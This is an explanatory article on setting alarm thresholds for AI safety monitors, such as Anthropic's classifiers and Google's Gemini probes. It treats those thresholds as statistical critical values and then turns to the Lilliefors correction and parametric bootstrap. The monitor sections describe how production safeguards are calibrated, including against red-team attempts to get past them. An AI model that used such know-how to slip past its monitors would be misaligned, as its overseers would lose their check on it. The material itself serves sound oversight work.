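# Setting a safety monitor's threshold from the same evaluation data: the Lilliefors problem and when its correction applies

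## How a safety monitor's threshold is set

A safety monitor is a program that runs beside a deployed AI model and looks for misuse or harmful output. Companies that offer large language models to the public use monitors because models trained to refuse dangerous requests sometimes comply anyway. A monitor reads the user's prompt, the model's response or the whole conversation and gives it a single number, the monitor score, which is higher for more suspicious text. When the score exceeds a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm. The company chooses how the system responds to an alarm, such as by cutting off the model's response, switching the user to a weaker model, passing the conversation to a slower and more accurate monitor, or calling in a person.

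Some monitors are language models trained to classify text. Others are probes, very small models that take as input the monitored model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its answer), so they take very little compute to run. The difference hardly matters for setting the threshold, because both kinds produce a score and someone has to decide what score is too high.

Developers usually set a monitor's threshold by looking at scores from evaluation data, which can create a problem similar to a known one in statistics. Lilliefors (1967) pointed out that the standard tables for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which checks whether a sample comes from a stated distribution, are not valid when the tester estimates that distribution's parameters from the same sample. Whether a monitor's threshold needs a similar correction depends on exactly how its developers set it.

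### False alarms and detections

Suppose an invented monitor scores conversations with a homework assistant. Benign conversations average 30 and harmful ones 60, and both sets of scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a standard deviation of 10. Real scores are rarely this tidy, but these numbers are easy to check.

The false alarm rate is the probability that the monitor flags a benign case. The detection rate is the probability that it flags a harmful one. Because the two curves overlap, no threshold gives a false alarm rate of zero and a detection rate of one, and moving the threshold trades one against the other:

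| Threshold | False alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 46.4 | 5% | 91% |
| 53.3 | 1% | 75% |
| 60.9 | 0.1% | 46% |

Because harmful conversations are rare, even a 1% false alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than detections. If 100 conversations in a million are harmful, a threshold of 53.3 catches 75 of them and also flags about 10,000 harmless ones. Developers of real systems therefore aim for rates well below 1%, even if that means missing considerably more harmful conversations.

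A strict threshold causes false alarms that users notice. In June 2026 the question "What is protein?" made Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest public model, hand over to a weaker one, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. Anthropic's classifiers block an adjustable band of requests, which it calls a "safety margin", although many of them are benign. It deliberately made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models in order to miss fewer harmful requests. Anthropic again chose a wider margin for Fable 5.1, knowing that some benign uses would stay blocked. Developers also adjust monitors after launch, so a false alarm rate measured at launch can be out of date within months. An August 2026 update cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's own testing, according to its *Improving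 Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

### The threshold as a critical value

*Null Hypothesis Significance Testing I* (Orloff and Bloom, 2014) introduces the statistical terms for this kind of decision. A test starts from a null hypothesis, the cautious default that the tester rejects only on strong evidence. For a monitor, the null hypothesis is that the case is benign. The test statistic is a number that the tester computes from the data, here the monitor score. The null distribution is the distribution of that number when the null hypothesis is true. For the homework monitor, it is the bell curve around 30.

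The tester then picks a level, which is the acceptable probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis, and finds the critical value, the point with that much of the null distribution to its right. At a level of 1%, the critical value for the homework monitor is 30 + 2.33 × 10, or 53.3, which is the threshold in the middle row of the table. Choosing a threshold of 53.3 is therefore the same as testing "this case is benign" at the 1% level. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, equate a false alarm with a type I error and a missed detection with a type II error. The detection rate is the power of the test.

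A p-value expresses the same comparison on a different scale. It is the probability that a benign case would score at least as high as the one observed. A homework conversation that scores 55 has a p-value of 0.6%, and the monitor flags it because that is below 1%. The probability that the conversation is benign is a different quantity, which also depends on how rare harmful conversations are. A score of 55 is about 20 times as common among harmful conversations as among benign ones, but if only one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, this one still has about a 99.8% chance of being benign.

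Setting the threshold is more complicated when a monitor scores a response repeatedly while the model is writing it. Schirmer and colleagues count a false alarm if the score crosses the threshold at any step of a safe conversation, so the test statistic is the most suspicious score in the whole conversation, and the null distribution has to describe that score. If the homework monitor checked each conversation 20 times, and the checks were independent, a threshold with a 1% false alarm rate per check would flag 18% of benign conversations.

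This all assumes that the null distribution is known. In Orloff and Bloom's main example, a coin that may or may not be fair, it can be calculated with arithmetic. They call such a null hypothesis simple, because it specifies the distribution completely. "This case is benign" is composite, because there are many kinds of benign conversation, and no formula gives their scores. Suppose that chemistry students ask the homework assistant innocent questions that score 40 on average. With the threshold at 53.3, the monitor flags 9% of their conversations. The textbook level of a composite hypothesis is the highest false rejection rate over all the cases it covers, so the homework monitor's level is at least 9%. Developers of monitors usually settle for an average rate over a collection of conversations that stands in for benign use, and they have to estimate that rate.

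A monitor's false rejection rate can therefore differ from the rate its developer aimed for. For any test, the intended rate is called the nominal level and the real rate is called the actual level. If benign homework conversations in fact score 33 on average instead of 30, a threshold with a nominal level of 1% has an actual level of 2.1%. One precaution is to calibrate on more than one collection of benign data. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) set monitors to flag 1% of 10,000 benign prompts, then recalibrated them on a second benign pool. Its findings about missed harmful requests held with both pools.

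### Two production systems

Anthropic's monitors against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse are a fairly pure case of a threshold as a critical value. For two of the systems that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared, they chose thresholds that gave a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a public collection of about a million real ChatGPT conversations. WildChat plays the part of the null distribution, 0.1% is the nominal level, and the threshold is the score that only one WildChat conversation in a thousand exceeds. No harmful example enters this calculation. (The target counts every refusal, so any harmful conversation in WildChat uses up part of the 0.1%.)

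On Anthropic's own traffic, the two systems refused 0.073% and 0.038% of queries, both below the nominal target of 0.1% for benign queries.

A third system works in two stages. A first monitor that needs little compute screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a better monitor, which decides whether to refuse. Cunningham and colleagues set the second monitor's threshold as before, at a 0.1% flag rate on WildChat when it runs alone. They set the first monitor's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of examples from their internal red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get past the safeguards. About 10% of traffic then went on to the second stage. That rate would be far too high for refusals, but a flag at the first stage only uses some extra compute.

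The same choice for the homework monitor would be to require it to catch 99% of harmful conversations. The threshold would then drop to 36.7, and the monitor would flag a quarter of the benign ones. In hypothesis-testing terms, the null hypothesis is now "this case is harmful", the harmful examples supply the null distribution, and the threshold is the critical value. The threshold's reliability depends on the red-team examples and hardly at all on WildChat.

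The two-stage system refused 0.036% of production traffic. One would expect a rate below 0.1% even if production traffic looked exactly like WildChat, because the system refuses a conversation only if both monitors flag it.

The final production system uses a probe in its first stage and combines the probe's score with a classifier's score in the second. Cunningham and colleagues do not report the rule used to set its thresholds. They report that the probe escalated about 5.5% of a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic and that the system flagged 0.05% of queries. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary for a general audience, gives the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper itself defines it as the share of all queries refused, including correct refusals. The figure is therefore an upper limit on the share of traffic wrongly refused, not strictly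 a false alarm rate.

Google went about it differently. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and they did not fix a false alarm rate in advance. They put a price on each kind of error and chose the threshold τ that made the total as small as possible on validation data, which are examples that a developer keeps out of training and uses for choices of this sort:

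$$\tau^{*}=\arg\min_{\tau}\ \frac{\sum_i w_i\, e_i(\tau)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $e_i(\tau)$ is the error rate on dataset $i$ when the threshold is τ, and $w_i$ is the weight of that dataset. False alarms on ordinary benign prompts have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on "hard negatives", innocent security questions that resemble attacks, 2. Kramár and colleagues list no validation data for hard negatives, so that last weight affects the test error they report but not the threshold. The weights affect the threshold mainly through the ten-to-one ratio between false alarms on ordinary prompts and misses.

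With weights of 50 and 5, the best threshold for the homework monitor is the score that is ten times as common among harmful conversations as among benign ones. That score is 52.7, which gives a false alarm rate of 1.2% and a detection rate of 77%. One could still call 52.7 a critical value at the 1.2% level, but nobody chose that level. It resulted from the weights and the shapes of both curves, so a different set of harmful examples would have changed it. Anthropic's 0.1% rule avoids this dependence because it uses only benign conversations, but it does not ensure that the threshold catches much harmful use.

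The weights are a matter of judgement. Kramár and colleagues first gave misses a weight of 1, then raised it once, to 5, after seeing extremely high miss rates. For the probe they eventually selected, the change raised the false alarm rate on short benign test prompts from 0.21% to 0.7% and cut the miss rate on short attacks from 16.7% to 8.6%. The same revision would lower the homework monitor's threshold from 58.0 to 52.7.

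### Three questions about a threshold

In all these procedures, developers set the threshold from evaluation data, so knowing only that they did so isn't enough to judge whether the nominal level can be trusted. Three more specific questions help readers judge this.

Lilliefors wrote about the case where the data being tested were also used to fit the null distribution. Suppose the operator of the homework assistant suspects something odd in last night's traffic, fits a bell curve to last night's scores, and then tests those same scores against the curve. Any odd conversations will already have shifted the curve towards their own scores. Neither Anthropic's 0.1% rule nor Google's weighted error works this way, because the conversations that the deployed monitor scores were not used to set its threshold.

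The WildChat threshold was set on separate data, so a new conversation does not affect the threshold it is compared with. The threshold still depends on which conversations were sampled for calibration. Only ten in every 10,000 lie above a 0.1% threshold, so a few unusual ones can shift it. The calibration data must also resemble the conversations the monitor is later used on. Schirmer and colleagues' guarantees explicitly require held-out calibration cases that are exchangeable with the deployment cases, meaning that a new case is statistically just like the old ones.

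Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold for its low validation error, and they used the same error to pick the best of 100 training runs for each type of probe. An error rate selected this way tends to look better than it is, so they report results on separate test prompts drawn from different sources. Cunningham and colleagues were less strict at one point in their experiments, when they chose the weights for combining pairs of monitors by looking for the lowest attack success rate on the test set itself. For the best pair, a plain average would have done almost as well, so the choice probably inflated that result very little.

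The answer can be yes to more than one of these questions for the same threshold. The Gemini threshold came from data other than the traffic it is applied to, and its developers also chose it because it did well on those data.

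## Why fitting the null distribution to the tested sample shrinks the statistic

The homework assistant's operator fits a bell curve to last night's scores and then tests those scores against it, which requires a measure of how far a sample lies from a curve. The usual choice is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which Lilliefors studied. Its behavior is simple when the curve is not derived from the sample. Fitting the curve to the sample removes that simplicity, which causes most of the trouble.

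### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic

For a sample of $n$ scores, the empirical distribution function $F_n(x)$ is the share of the scores that are at or below $x$. On a graph it is a staircase that climbs from 0 to 1, rising by $1/n$ at each score. The distribution under test has a smooth counterpart, $F_0(x)$, which is the probability of a score at or below $x$. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic $D$ is the largest vertical distance between the staircase and the curve:

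$$D=\sup_x\,\lvert F_n(x)-F_0(x)\rvert$$

The symbol sup means the largest value of the gap, including one that the gap only approaches just before a step. A large $D$ is evidence that the sample did not come from $F_0$.

*The Kolmogorov-Smirnov Test for Goodness of Fit* (Massey, 1951) gives a table of critical values for $D$. When the null hypothesis is true, $D$ reaches 0.410 in only 5% of samples of ten observations. Above 35 observations, the 5% critical value is about $1.36/\sqrt{n}$.

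The same table works for bell curves, exponential curves and any other continuous distribution, as long as the tester has specified it completely. Replacing each score with the share of the null distribution that lies below it keeps the scores in order and leaves every vertical gap as it was, so $D$ doesn't change. If the null hypothesis is true, a tenth of all scores should fall in the lowest tenth of the distribution, a tenth in the next, and so on. The new values are therefore random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and $D$ has the same null distribution as it would for any $n$ such numbers, whatever the shape of the original curve.

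This argument holds only if the tester fixed the curve without looking at the sample. If the tester instead sets the curve from the sample's own mean and standard deviation, each replaced score depends on all the other scores, so the replaced scores no longer behave like independent random numbers.

### Five scores by hand

Suppose last night's sample contains five conversations, with scores of 26, 32, 34, 42 and 46. The operator could test them against the known benign curve, with a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 10, or against a curve with the sample's own mean of 36 and standard deviation of 8.

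The largest gap always occurs at a score, just before or just after the staircase rises, so each curve has only ten gaps to check. The table gives the larger of the two gaps at each score.

| Score | Staircase before and after | Fixed curve | Larger gap | Fitted curve | Larger gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 0 and 0.2 | 0.345 | 0.345 | 0.106 | 0.106 |
| 32 | 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.579 | **0.379** | 0.309 | 0.109 |
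| 34 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.655 | 0.255 | 0.401 | **0.199** |
| 42 | 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.885 | 0.285 | 0.773 | 0.173 |
| 46 | 0.8 and 1 | 0.945 | 0.145 | 0.894 | 0.106 |

$D$ is 0.379 against the fixed curve and 0.199 against the fitted one. Four of the five scores are above 30, so the fixed curve lies above the staircase over nearly the whole range. The fitted curve is centered on the scores, and the staircase crosses it several times.

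Neither value comes near 0.565, the standard 5% critical value for five observations. But that is a poor comparison for the fitted curve, because fitting rules out many of the ways a sample can produce a large $D$ under the standard table. When five scores come from the benign curve, they all land on the same side of its mean in one sample out of 16, and this alone pushes $D$ to 0.5 or more. This can't happen with the fitted curve, because its mean is the sample mean, and the scores can't all lie on one side of that.

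Fitting the mean and standard deviation to the sample usually lowers $D$, so the critical values must be lower too. It doesn't lower $D$ in every sample, because the sample mean and standard deviation are not the values that minimize $D$.

### Lilliefors's critical values

Massey wrote in 1951 that the test is correct only for a completely specified distribution. He said that nobody knew the distribution of $D$ with estimated parameters, and that he expected the critical values to be lower. Testers could easily adjust the older chi-square test, which counts observations in bins, for estimated parameters by reducing the number of degrees of freedom, but Massey knew of no such adjustment for $D$.

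In a small experiment, he drew 100 samples of ten from a known normal distribution, plotted each on probability paper (on which a normal distribution appears as a straight line) and fitted a line by eye. The 95th percentile of $D$ was 0.29, compared with 0.41 in his table, and $D$ never exceeded the standard 10% value. A hundred samples fitted by eye give only a rough estimate of a percentile, but the difference was too large to be an accident.

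In *On Tests of Normality and Other Tests of Goodness of Fit* (1955), Kac, Kiefer and Wolfowitz tabulated the distribution that $\sqrt{n}\,D$ approaches in large samples when the normal curve has the sample's own mean and variance. There was still no table for samples of 10 or 20 observations.

Lilliefors published a table of critical values in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* in 1967. He obtained them by simulation, drawing samples from a normal distribution and computing $D$ for each against a normal curve with that sample's mean and standard deviation. J. van Soest independently did much the same in the same year. According to Molin and Abdi's *New Table and Numerical Approximations for Kolmogorov-Smirnov/Lilliefors/Van Soest Normality Test* (1998), both used 1,000 samples for each sample size, and their critical values agree to within about 1%.

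With only 1,000 samples, some random error remained in the table. Dallal and Wilkinson (1986) published corrected values in *An Analytic Approximation to the Distribution of Lilliefors's Test Statistic for Normality*, and Molin and Abdi later simulated 100,000 samples for each sample size. These revisions are tiny compared with the gap between any of the corrected tables and the standard one. In the table below, the standard values are Massey's. The corrected values up to $n=50$ are Molin and Abdi's, and the rest are Dallal and Wilkinson's, as Perktold (2011) entered them in statsmodels, a Python statistics library.

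| n | Standard 5% | Corrected 5% | Ratio | Standard 20% | Corrected 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.565 | 0.343 | 0.61 | 0.446 | 0.396 |
| 10 | 0.410 | 0.262 | 0.64 | 0.322 | 0.304 |
| 20 | 0.294 | 0.192 | 0.65 | 0.231 | 0.223 |
| 50 | 0.192 | 0.125 | 0.65 | 0.151 | 0.146 |
| 100 | 0.136 | 0.089 | 0.65 | 0.107 | 0.104 |
| 400 | 0.068 | 0.045 | 0.66 | 0.054 | 0.052 |
| 900 | 0.045 | 0.030 | 0.66 | 0.036 | 0.035 |

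The corrected critical values are about two-thirds of the standard ones. At $n=50$, for example, Molin and Abdi's 5% value is 0.1246, compared with about 0.19 for the standard test.

In every row of the last two columns, the corrected 1% value is lower than the standard 20% value. Suppose the operator tests 50 scores against a bell curve fitted to those same scores and gets a $D$ of 0.15. By the standard table, more than a fifth of samples from a true null distribution would give a $D$ at least that large, but by the corrected table fewer than one in a hundred would.

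One corrected table is enough for all normal distributions. Moving or stretching the sample moves and stretches the fitted curve with it, so the null distribution of $D$ does not depend on the true mean and standard deviation. Statisticians call such a statistic pivotal. Other families of distributions need their own tables. Lilliefors published one for the exponential distribution in 1969, and its 5% critical value in large samples is about $1.06/\sqrt{n}$, compared with $0.886/\sqrt{n}$ for the normal.

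### The variance that fitting removes

The simulations show that $D$ shrinks and by how much. The reason comes from Durbin's (1973) *Weak Convergence of the Sample Distribution Function when Parameters are Estimated*, which derives the large-sample behaviour of the gap between the staircase and a fitted curve for a general class of estimators.

Take a single point $t$ on the score axis. Write $F_\theta$ for the true curve, where $\theta$ stands for its parameters, and $F_{\hat\theta}$ for the fitted curve. Then

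$$F_n(t)-F_\theta(t)=\big[F_n(t)-F_{\hat\theta}(t)\big]+\big[F_{\hat\theta}(t)-F_\theta(t)\big]$$

The left side is the gap between the sample and the truth, which the standard table describes. The first bracket is the gap the tester measures after fitting. The second is how far the fit has moved the curve from the truth towards the sample.

$F_n(t)$ is the share of $n$ independent cases that fall below $t$, so its variance is $F_\theta(t)[1-F_\theta(t)]/n$. Multiplying by $\sqrt{n}$ cancels the $1/n$, so the left-hand side has variance $F_\theta(t)[1-F_\theta(t)]$.

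Now suppose the tester's estimates are efficient, meaning that in large samples no other well-behaved estimator has a smaller variance. Maximum likelihood estimates normally have this property, and for a normal distribution they are the sample mean and standard deviation. With efficient estimates, the two brackets are uncorrelated in large samples. If they were correlated, the tester could use the gap that remained after fitting to correct the estimates and reduce their variance, which is impossible if the estimates are already efficient.

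The variances of uncorrelated quantities add up. The variance of the gap that the tester measures is therefore the variance of the original gap minus the variance of the curve's movement:

$$V(t)=F_\theta(t)\,[1-F_\theta(t)]-g(t)^{\top}I^{-1}g(t)$$

$g(t)$ lists how fast the curve's height at $t$ changes as each parameter changes. $I^{-1}$, the inverse of the Fisher information, describes how much the estimates vary from sample to sample. The subtracted term is a variance, so it can't be negative, and for a normal distribution it is positive at every point.

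The result depends on having efficient estimates from the same sample. Cui, Li and Liu (2026), in *Crossing the Kolmogorov–Smirnov Boundary*, give the covariance for estimators more generally. It contains two terms for the correlation between the sample and the estimates, with a minus sign, and one for the variance of the estimates, with a plus sign. With efficient estimates, all three have the same size at any given point, which leaves one of them subtracted. (With parameters estimated from separate data, the two negative terms disappear and the gap gets wider.)

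The median of the normal distribution is the easiest place to put in numbers. Measure scores in standard deviations from the true mean, so that the median is at 0. Half of all scores should fall below it, and the variance of the original gap is $0.5\times0.5=0.25$. The height of the fitted curve at 0 is about $0.5-0.399\,\bar{x}$, where $\bar{x}$ is the sample mean and 0.399, or $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, is the height of the bell at its centre. After multiplication by $\sqrt{n}$, the sample mean has a variance of 1, so the movement of the curve has a variance of $0.399^2$, or $1/(2\pi)$. What is left is

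$$0.25-\frac{1}{2\pi}=0.091$$

At the true median, fitting the null distribution to the sample reduces the standard deviation of the gap between the empirical and fitted cumulative distributions from 0.50 to 0.30. If the sample has too many low scores, the empirical distribution is too high at this point. But those scores also lower the sample mean, which shifts the fitted curve to the left and raises it there, closing much of the gap. Estimating the standard deviation has no effect here, because changing the spread of a normal distribution still leaves half of it on each side of its centre.

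Away from the median it does have an effect. Milošević, Nikitin and Obradović (2021), in *Bahadur efficiency of EDF based normality tests when parameters are estimated*, write out the covariance for a normal distribution with both parameters estimated. At a single point $x$ it gives the variance

$$\Phi(x)[1-\Phi(x)]-\varphi(x)^2-\tfrac{1}{2}x^2\varphi(x)^2$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function and $\varphi$ is the height of the bell. The term with $\varphi(x)^2$ alone comes from estimating the mean, and the last term from estimating the standard deviation.

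| Distance from the mean, in standard deviations | Spread of the gap, curve known | Spread of the gap, curve fitted | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.301 | 40% |
| 1 | 0.365 | 0.214 | 42% |
| 2 | 0.149 | 0.116 | 22% |
| 3 | 0.037 | 0.035 | 4% |

The spread is the standard deviation of the gap multiplied by $\sqrt{n}$. $D$ is the largest gap, and it usually occurs in the middle of the distribution, where fitting shrinks the gaps most. Three standard deviations from the mean, close to the homework monitor's 0.1% threshold, fitting barely changes the gap.

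The 5% critical value of $D$ falls by 35%, slightly less than the spread at the median does, because $D$ is the maximum gap over all points. Fitting a mean and a standard deviation removes broad deviations, in which the staircase stays on one side of the curve for a long stretch. The remaining gap changes sign more often, so it has more separate chances to be large somewhere.

The exponential distribution needs a smaller correction because it has only one parameter to fit. By the same calculation, the variance at its median falls from 0.25 to 0.13, which reduces the standard deviation by 28%.

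### Why a larger sample does not help

The problem doesn't fade as the sample grows. With a million conversations, the sample mean is very close to the true mean, so the fitted curve is very close to the true curve. But the sample's own distance from the true curve is also very small. Both gaps shrink roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, so fitting still reduces the statistic by about the same fraction on average.

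Estimation error still matters in large samples, because $D$ shrinks at the same rate. With 100 benign homework conversations, the sample mean is typically off by 1 point, which moves the fitted curve by about 0.04 at the median. The typical gap there between the empirical distribution and the true curve is 0.05. With 10,000 conversations, the mean is typically off by 0.1 points and the curve moves by 0.004, but the typical gap is now 0.005. In both cases the movement is 80% as large as the gap that the tester is trying to judge. This ratio stays the same because the movement and the gap are both proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

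The ratios in the table of critical values also stay at about 0.65 from 20 observations to 900. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) reports a simulated 5% value of 0.0074 for 15,494 observations, compared with 0.0109 in the standard table. Lilliefors's large-sample formula, $0.886/\sqrt{n}$, gives 0.0071, so the simulated value may be slightly high, but it is still far below the standard one.

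Steinskog, Tjøstheim and Kvamstø (2007), in *A Cautionary Note on the Use of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov Test for Normality*, made this point to climate researchers, who often used the uncorrected test. They called the resulting errors "systematic and drastic" and warned that this was not a small-sample problem. They also noted that people sometimes confuse Lilliefors's version with the original test. Both use the same formula for $D$ and differ only in where the curve comes from and which table goes with it. Readers therefore can't always tell from the test's name which table the tester used.

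### Too few rejections

A tester who fits the null distribution to the sample and then uses the standard table will hardly ever reject a true null hypothesis. Cui and colleagues simulated this with 2,000 normal samples of 100 observations each, at a nominal level of 5%. The test rejected the null hypothesis for 5.1% of the samples when it used the true mean and standard deviation, but for 0.0% when it used fitted values and the same critical value. For exponential samples with a fitted rate parameter, the figure was 0.7%.

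The probability of exceeding the standard 5% critical value with 100 observations is about 0.01%, according to Dallal and Wilkinson's approximation as programmed by Perktold. This is roughly 500 times lower than the nominal level, and two thousand samples are too few to measure a rate so close to zero.

People who test whether a sample fits a curve often hope that it does, so a test that almost never rejects falsely reassures them, even though it produces fewer false rejections than intended. Forêt, Wilson and Burden (2008), in *Empirical distribution of k-word matches in biological sequences*, found this problem in earlier studies of whether a measure of similarity between DNA sequences followed its theoretical distribution. Those studies had mostly estimated the mean and variance from the simulated data under test, and so had claimed better agreement than there was. When Forêt and colleagues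 repeated the tests with a mean and variance calculated from theory, the p-values were generally smaller.

An uncorrected p-value can be far off even when the correction doesn't change the test's decision. Cui and colleagues fitted a lognormal distribution (one in which the logarithms of the values are normal) to a standard set of earthquake measurements, and the correction lowered the p-value from 0.016 to below 0.001. For the volumes of a set of trees, it lowered the p-value from 0.913 to 0.590. In both cases, a tester using the 5% level would reach the same decision without the correction, but would badly misjudge the strength of the evidence.

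The test also loses power. Suppose a tenth of last night's conversations with the homework assistant were harmful and scored around 60. The whole night's traffic then has a mean of 33 and a standard deviation of 13.5. The largest difference between its distribution and the known benign curve is 0.087, but the largest difference from a bell curve with the traffic's own mean and standard deviation is only 0.066. A difference of 0.066 reaches the corrected 5% value at about 180 conversations and the standard 5% value at about 420, though sampling noise makes both figures approximate. An operator who wrongly uses the standard table therefore needs about 2.4 times as much data for the same difference to count as significant, and this ratio holds for a difference of any size because it equals (1.36/0.886)².

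The correction recovers only this second loss. The harmful conversations have already shifted the fitted curve towards their own scores, and changing the critical values does not reverse the resulting fall in the statistic from 0.087 to 0.066. Fitting can even remove the signal entirely. If every conversation scored 10 points higher than usual, the scores would differ from the known benign curve by 0.38, but a bell curve fitted to them would match perfectly. A fitted test can only check whether the scores follow some bell curve. An operator who wants to know whether they follow last month's curve has to keep that curve and test against it.

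Using the wrong table does no harm when $D$ exceeds even the standard critical value, because, as Massey pointed out, the result is then also significant by the lower, correct one. With enough real data this will happen often, because real scores never follow a bell curve exactly and the critical value keeps shrinking as the sample grows. Forêt and colleagues noticed that their p-values kept falling as they simulated more data, for the same reason. The mistake does the most damage when the misfit is moderate and $D$ falls between the two critical values.

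Even with the right table, $D$ is not the most sensitive statistic for this job. Milošević and colleagues compared five tests of normality in large samples against the likelihood ratio test, the best possible by their criterion. When a few observations came from a second normal distribution with a mean one standard deviation higher, the efficiency of $D$ was 0.20. The efficiency of the Anderson-Darling statistic, which averages the squared gaps and gives extra weight to the tails, was 0.46. It also measures gaps from a fitted curve, so it needs its own corrected critical values.

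## Computing correct critical values by simulation

Lilliefors's tables cover only the statistic $D$ for normal and exponential curves. The operator of the homework assistant may want to fit another curve or use the Anderson-Darling statistic. They can then repeat Lilliefors's simulation on a computer for their own curve, statistic and sample size.

### Simulating and refitting

The procedure for a sample of $n$ scores is:

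1. Fit the chosen family of curves to the real scores and compute $D$ against the fitted curve.
2. Draw $n$ new scores at random from the fitted curve.
3. Fit the family again, by the same method, to the new scores.
4. Compute $D$ between the new scores and the newly fitted curve.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, say $B$ times.

The 5% critical value is the value that 5% of the simulated $D$s exceed. The p-value is

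$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of simulated } D \text{ at least as large as the real } D}{B+1}$$

Statisticians call this the parametric bootstrap. *Goodness-of-fit testing based on a weighted bootstrap* (Kojadinovic and Yan, 2012) describes it as the simplest way to carry out such tests.

Last night's five scores from the previous section were 26, 32, 34, 42 and 46. Their fitted curve has a mean of 36 and a standard deviation of 8, and $D$ is 0.199. If the computer draws 33, 36, 40, 46 and 50 from that curve, the new scores have a mean of 41 and a standard deviation of 7. Against a curve with those values, their $D$ is 0.162. That is below 0.199, so this round adds nothing to the count.

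"By the same method" in step 3 matters because $D$ depends on how the standard deviation is estimated. The standard deviation of 8 comes from dividing the sum of squares by four, one less than the number of scores. Dividing by five, as maximum likelihood does, raises $D$ for the real scores from 0.199 to 0.210. Either divisor is fine, but the tester has to use the same one for the simulated samples.

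The refitting must also include any choice that the tester made by looking at the data. One example is in Novack-Gottshall and Wang (2026), in *Lilliefors-Corrected Kolmogorov-Smirnov Goodness-of-Fit Tests*, the manual for a package in the statistics language R. The package can test whether a sample comes from a mixture of several normal distributions, which would suit benign homework conversations if chemistry questions formed a second hump. It chooses between one and nine components for the real sample, then chooses again for every simulated one. A simulated sample from a two-component curve may look more like three components, and the package then fits three. A tester who forces it to fit two is testing a narrower null hypothesis. (Searching for the best threshold is another such choice.)

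### The fixed-parameter mistake

A tester who leaves out step 3 measures each simulated sample against the curve fitted to the real scores. This is an easy mistake to make because the tester has already estimated that curve's mean and standard deviation. In the example, the five simulated scores would be compared with a curve with a mean of 36 and a standard deviation of 8, and their $D$ would be 0.354 instead of 0.162. The round would then count towards the p-value, even though the simulated scores fit a bell curve better than the real ones do.

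Capasso, Alessi and colleagues (2008) ran both versions for a normal distribution in *On approximating the distributions of goodness-of-fit test statistics*. The table gives their 5% critical values from 10,000 simulated samples at each sample size. They scaled $D$ by roughly $\sqrt{n}$ to make values comparable across sample sizes.

| n | $D$, refitted | $D$, fixed | Anderson-Darling, refitted | Anderson-Darling, fixed |
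|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.865 | 1.348 | 0.74 | 2.77 |
| 100 | 0.897 | 1.359 | 0.74 | 2.47 |
| 1,000 | 0.912 | 1.361 | 0.76 | 2.51 |
| 5,000 | 0.912 | 1.361 | 0.76 | 2.51 |

With 100 observations, the critical value of $D$ is 0.897 with refitting and 1.359 without. The gap is almost the same at 5,000. Simulating without refitting reproduces the standard table that Lilliefors warned against. It gives about 1.36 throughout, which is the large-sample constant in Massey's table, because it measures simulated samples against the same curve that produced them, as that table assumes.

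The error is even larger for the Anderson-Darling statistic, where the mistaken critical value is more than three times the correct one. Part of the difference arises because the statistic squares the gaps, but even after taking square roots, the correct value at $n=100$ is only 55% of the mistaken one, compared with 66% for $D$.

Capasso and colleagues suspected that the mistake was more common than it might seem, because they had found no clear practical instructions for the simulation. Zeimbekakis, Schifano and Yan (2024), in *On Misuses of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov Test for One-Sample Goodness-of-Fit*, remark that people have several times "discovered" the underlying problem, which is that the test rejects too rarely when parameters are estimated.

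The simulation has to repeat what the tester did to the real data. Simulating with fixed parameters is therefore correct when the tester fixed them without using the sample. For example, an operator who compares last night's scores with last month's curve, taken as given, should not refit the curve in the simulation.

### Why the p-value has an extra 1

The 1 in the numerator and denominator counts the real sample. If the null hypothesis is true and the simulated values of $D$ have the same distribution as the real one, the real $D$ is equally likely to take any of the $B+1$ places when all the values are ranked. The probability that it is among the $k$ largest is therefore $k/(B+1)$, which is what the formula gives.

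Many people instead divide the count by $B$, which estimates the same tail probability without bias. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that this makes the test reject too often. At a nominal level $\alpha$, the actual level is

$$\frac{\lfloor B\alpha\rfloor+1}{B+1}$$

where $\lfloor B\alpha\rfloor$ is $B\alpha$ rounded down. For a nominal level of 5%, that comes to 9.5% with 20 simulations, 5.9% with 100 and 5.1% with 1,000.

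The error is negligible for a single test with a thousand simulations, but it becomes serious when someone runs many tests and looks for the smallest p-values. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes with 1,000 random reshufflings each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 will get a p-value of exactly zero, which no correction for multiple testing can change.

Adding simulations can also lower the test's power, according to *More Permutations Do Not Always Increase Power* (2026). At level $\alpha = 5\%$, a test with $B=19$ simulations rejects only if no simulated value reaches the real $D$. The same rule applies at $B=38$, but twice as many simulated values could reach it. If the real $D$ is large enough that only 1% of simulated values reach it, the test rejects with probability 83% at $B=19$, 68% at $B=38$ and 94% at $B=39$, where the rule first allows one simulated value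 to reach the real $D$. The drop comes from rounding, and a tester can avoid it by choosing $B$ so that $\alpha(B+1)$ is a whole number.

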